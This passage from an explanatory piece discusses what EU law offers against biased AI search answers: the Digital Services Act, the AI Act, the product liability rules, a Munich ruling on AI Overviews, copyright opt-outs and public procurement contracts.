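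A regulator has more options. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest search engines, including Google's, must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The Commission can demand internal data, so it could investigate the August 2026 answers using evidence that journalists couldn't get. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment also gives the Commission powers under the AI Act over AI built into such search engines, but most of that Act's duties on bias don't apply to ordinary search answers because they are not on the high-risk list.

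The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for insult. The Munich ruling against Google over AI Overviews concerned incorrect information, so it would be of limited use against a stereotype that contains no checkable claim about a particular person.

Suing over an omitted perspective is harder still, because neither system gives a community a right to appear in a training corpus or a model's answers. EU copyright law lets a publisher keep its articles out of much commercial training, but doesn't require a developer to include them. The public summaries can at least help a community show that a developer left out its main publications. A public body that buys a model has more leverage, because its contract can require accurate coverage of local languages and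 knowledge, much as US agencies now require neutrality.
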